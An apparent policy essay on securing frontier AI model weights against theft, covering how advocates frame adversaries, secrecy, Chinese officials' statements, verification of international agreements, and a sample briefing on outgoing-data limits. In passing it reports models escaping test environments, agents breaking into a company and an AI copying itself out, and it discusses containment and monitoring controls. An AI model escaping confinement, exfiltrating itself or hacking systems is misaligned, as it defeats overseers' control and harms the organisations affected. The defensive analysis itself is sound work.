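On 30 September 2026 Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about the theft of model weights. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy responded immediately.

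Khanna asked about theft attempts by any hostile actor, so a company couldn't answer fully by discussing China alone. He warned that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, while theft by China could erase the American lead with one click. A reader who cares about only one of these dangers still has a reason to support his request.

Khanna belongs to the minority party and can't compel the companies to answer his letters. He didn't explain why theft by a non-state actor would be worse for humanity than theft by a state. A small group might be more willing to use a model for mass murder, but it would probably have fewer chips, less expertise and less chance of stealing the weights.

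### What the choice of danger changes

The table shows which controls an official would probably favour after hearing about only one danger.

| Danger the official hears about | Controls likely to get money | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China catches up | Counter-intelligence, network isolation, action against distillation | Gangs, ordinary insiders and misaligned models get little attention |
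| Terrorists or criminals get a weapon | Tests for dangerous abilities, protection up to SL3 | A state can still get through |
| An enemy sabotages AI | Guards, supplier checks, spare parts and backups | Each backup of the weights is another copy to steal |
| AI acts against its developer | Confinement, monitoring, caps on outgoing data | A recruited employee can still carry out a drive |

A cap on outgoing data hinders China as well as runaway AI, and supplier checks hinder some criminals as well as China. But a budget official who has heard only about runaway AI has no reason to fund background checks, and one who has heard only about China may fund a blacklist of Chinese suppliers before anything else.

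Secrecy is easier to justify when the named adversary is a foreign spy. The House Homeland Security Committee put some of its November material in a classified annex. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The legislators who worried about escaping models were asking for open hearings at about the same time.

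Too much secrecy can undermine the policy it is meant to protect. On 12 June 2026, the administration used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Secretary what risk his department had seen and what analysis it had done, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards.

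A letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released in August warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models. It noted that the share price of a Chinese AI company on an American trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the suspension. Many things move share prices, so this is weak evidence that customers switched. The letter's stronger example is that, after the July hacking incident, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models kept refusing the work.

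Arnold, who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, doubts that transparency alone can protect AI companies from China. A company could reasonably keep the design of its defences secret and publish the results of testing them. A foreign spy would learn little from those results, provided the company fixed any flaws before publishing.

Slowing research to improve security is the hardest tradeoff for an official who cares mainly about the lead over China. Suppose a theft would erase the seven-month lead, and a new control would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 10%. On average, the control would save 0.7 months of lead, or about three weeks. If it delays research by six weeks, an official who counts only the lead should reject it. The same official might accept the delay after also considering the harm that a terrorist group or an escaped model could do.

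Nevo and the Institute for Security and Technology try to avoid this trade by presenting SL5 as something to prepare now and switch on later, which they call "optionality". The word appeals to officials who want speed. But an official who has funded the preparation may never switch SL5 on, especially if rivals are close behind at the time of the decision.

### How Beijing describes the same models

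On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published an article on AI in a magazine of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks, starting with the threat to the Communist Party's political control. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own hacking.

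Chen also feared that foreign spy agencies would use AI to collect state data and trade secrets, as Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports. He warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security to justify technology controls and closed systems. Jiang's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025) reports that a year earlier he had called foreign efforts to suppress China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. By 2026 he was also naming particular American models.

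Chen's ministry defends Chinese networks and spies abroad. If it had a copy of Mythos, it could look for flaws in Chinese systems before American agencies found them, so it has a defensive reason to steal the model as well as an offensive one. His article is therefore decent evidence of a motive to steal the weights, but not of a plan to do so.

The article also shows how American arguments sound in Beijing. An American official may call closed, well-guarded weights a precaution, but Chen describes closed systems as part of an attempt to hold China back. Advocates in Washington make his interpretation more convincing when they promise that weight security will preserve American dominance.

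### When to lead with one adversary

An advocate who worries about several adversaries may still have good reasons to open with one. Officials have limited time and a defined job, and they may see a list of six threats as someone else's responsibility. The audience may also have made its priorities clear. Alper reports that President Trump has repeatedly played down fears of uncontrollable AI and stressed the competition with China. A White House aide will therefore probably find it easier to pass on a memo about China.

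Even companies choose their emphasis this way. In 2025, Anthropic set up a council of former senators and security officials to advise on how to help the United States and its allies keep a technological edge, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also warned about criminals and North Korean job fraud in the same announcements.

An advocate can honestly lead with one adversary if the control hinders that adversary and the advocate also mentions the others. This emphasis becomes misleading when the official would choose differently after hearing the full argument. In the earlier example of four possible thieves, an official who counted only the leading state preferred the targeted control, even though the general one left a lower total risk.

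If an advocate mainly fears a misaligned model but talks only about Chinese spies, an official might respond by screening staff more strictly, which does nothing to contain a model. Support could also disappear if relations with China improved. And if the official later discovers the advocate's real motive, the advocate's next warning will be less convincing.

A simple way to avoid misleading the official about other adversaries is to name them in the second paragraph and say which one worries the advocate most. The official can still repeat the argument about China to a superior.

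### Objections, and what can be said in reply

Critics often say advocates exaggerate. They have a point, since nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Meserole told Congress that AI hacking risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate". Martin reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI could transform hacking within months. By mid-September, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but attacks had not risen in proportion.

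Advocates can describe the steady growth in AI models' abilities instead of predicting a disaster. Meserole cites researchers who forecast in early 2025 that the best model would score 87% on a software engineering test a year later. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93%. Defences against states take years to build, so this trend is a reason to start early even without a confirmed theft.

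Advocates who cite a warning should also report any reassurance that came with it. When the NSA warned about encryption in December 2026, it and other officials added in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah. UDN reports that the agency is concerned an adversary could steal the AI companies' discoveries or make the same discoveries through its own research. Weight security would address only the theft, and only if the discovery was in the model or on the same protected systems.

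A more serious problem with the China argument is that it can cast suspicion on Chinese-born staff. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said that it treated people of Chinese origin as suspects. An advocate can answer that good controls apply to everyone with the same access, but managers may still react to the argument by no longer promoting Chinese colleagues. A proposal should therefore state that it vets people by what they can access, so that the most nervous managers aren't left to decide whom to trust.

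Weight security also concentrates power. Khanna wrote that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. If these companies protect their weights well, they and the agencies that help them will control the strongest models, and smaller developers may be unable to afford the same protection. *America's Superintelligence Project* warned that a secure national project could also concentrate power.

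Publishing the weights would spread the power, but it would also give the weights to every adversary the controls are meant to stop. A better answer is to attach conditions to government help, such as outside audits, public reports to legislators and limits on how agencies may use the models. This is only a partial answer, because security does not make whoever holds the weights accountable, and officials who want the security may not want the conditions.

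The last common objection is that talk of a Chinese threat fuels an arms race. Protecting one's own model weights takes nothing from China, unlike restricting its chip supply. Better security could slow the race, because a developer that expects to keep its lead has less reason to skip tests. But a government that feels secure could also use the time to build faster. The objection applies strongly to speeches about dominance but much less to a cap on outgoing data, which would protect a Beijing developer's weights just as well.

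### Weight security as a basis for agreements

A government won't accept limits on its own AI if it thinks a rival can secretly break them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, co-written by Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, examines how countries could check each other's compliance. Such checks might be unnecessary if chip export controls and very strong weight security kept the United States ahead, because it could then regulate the most advanced AI alone, at least for a while.

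If governments do want an agreement, weight security makes several checks possible. One is the monitoring of AI use mentioned earlier, which works only if no copy can leave the monitored buildings. Security also makes it harder for a government to blame a forbidden use on a stolen copy.

Confidential computing could help inspectors test a model without receiving its weights. Both governments would approve the test program, the chip would run only that program, and the hardware would show that the tested model was the one in service. Existing chips may not be secure enough to prevent a state from cheating.

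A limit on data leaving a group of chips can also keep them from joining a large training run elsewhere, while still allowing enough traffic for a model's written answers. With a cap of one megabit per second, a site would need about 185 days to send a single two-terabyte training correction. If engineers compressed the correction a thousandfold, sending it would take about four and a half hours, so inspectors would need a lower cap or additional checks.

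China's public position leaves some room for this. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks Beijing approaches AI safety talks as a rival and won't trade away political security. But the day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI framework that treats loss of control as a core risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

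Another official at the regulator, Wang Lihong, pointed to frontier models that had escaped their test environments and reached outside systems, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Wang would recognise the fear behind the American letters of August, despite accusing other countries of "technological hegemony" in the same speech. That shared fear is a better starting point for talks than a promise to stay ahead.

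Most of the checks needed to verify an agreement between governments still require years of research, and each government would have to let in the other's inspectors. A developer that builds its defences entirely in secret may also be unable to convince anyone abroad that they work. Advocates who want an agreement should therefore ask from the start for controls that outsiders can verify.

### A one-page briefing

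The example briefing below is for a White House official who coordinates AI policy. It proposes one control, a hardware limit on outgoing data, because the limit works the same way whoever the thief is. Nevo already suggests that CISA and CAISI give developers technical support for such limits. The briefing opens with China because that is the threat the official handles, and it names the other threats right after.

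| Limiting how fast AI model weights can leave | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Direct CISA and CAISI to publish a tested specification within a year for hardware that limits data leaving the systems where developers train and store frontier models. Ask the Defense Department to require it in new contracts. |
| Threat | Chinese intelligence could break into an American developer, copy its best model and run it without safeguards. The Financial Times reported this month that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the level meant to stop criminal groups. There is no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model. |
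| Other adversaries | The limit also slows smaller states, criminals, employees who send files over the network, and an AI model that tries to copy itself out. |
| Evidence | At one megabit per second, one terabyte takes 93 days to leave. Tests on a small model suggest that a thief could compress the weights 14-fold, which cuts this to about a week. The limit should therefore be much lower. RAND's suggestion of 5% of the model's size per year would stretch the same theft to about 17 months. Anthropic began using early limits in 2025, but there is no public test of one against a team with a state's resources. |
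| Cost | There is no reliable public price. Staff must first record what data leaves and why. Some research will wait, and finished models will need a separate, guarded delivery route. A one-month trial at one developer would give a first estimate. |
| What it will not stop | Someone carrying out a drive, sabotage, misuse inside the company, the theft of short documents, or rivals who train on the model's public answers. Systems that serve the public send out too much data for a limit this low and need other protection. |
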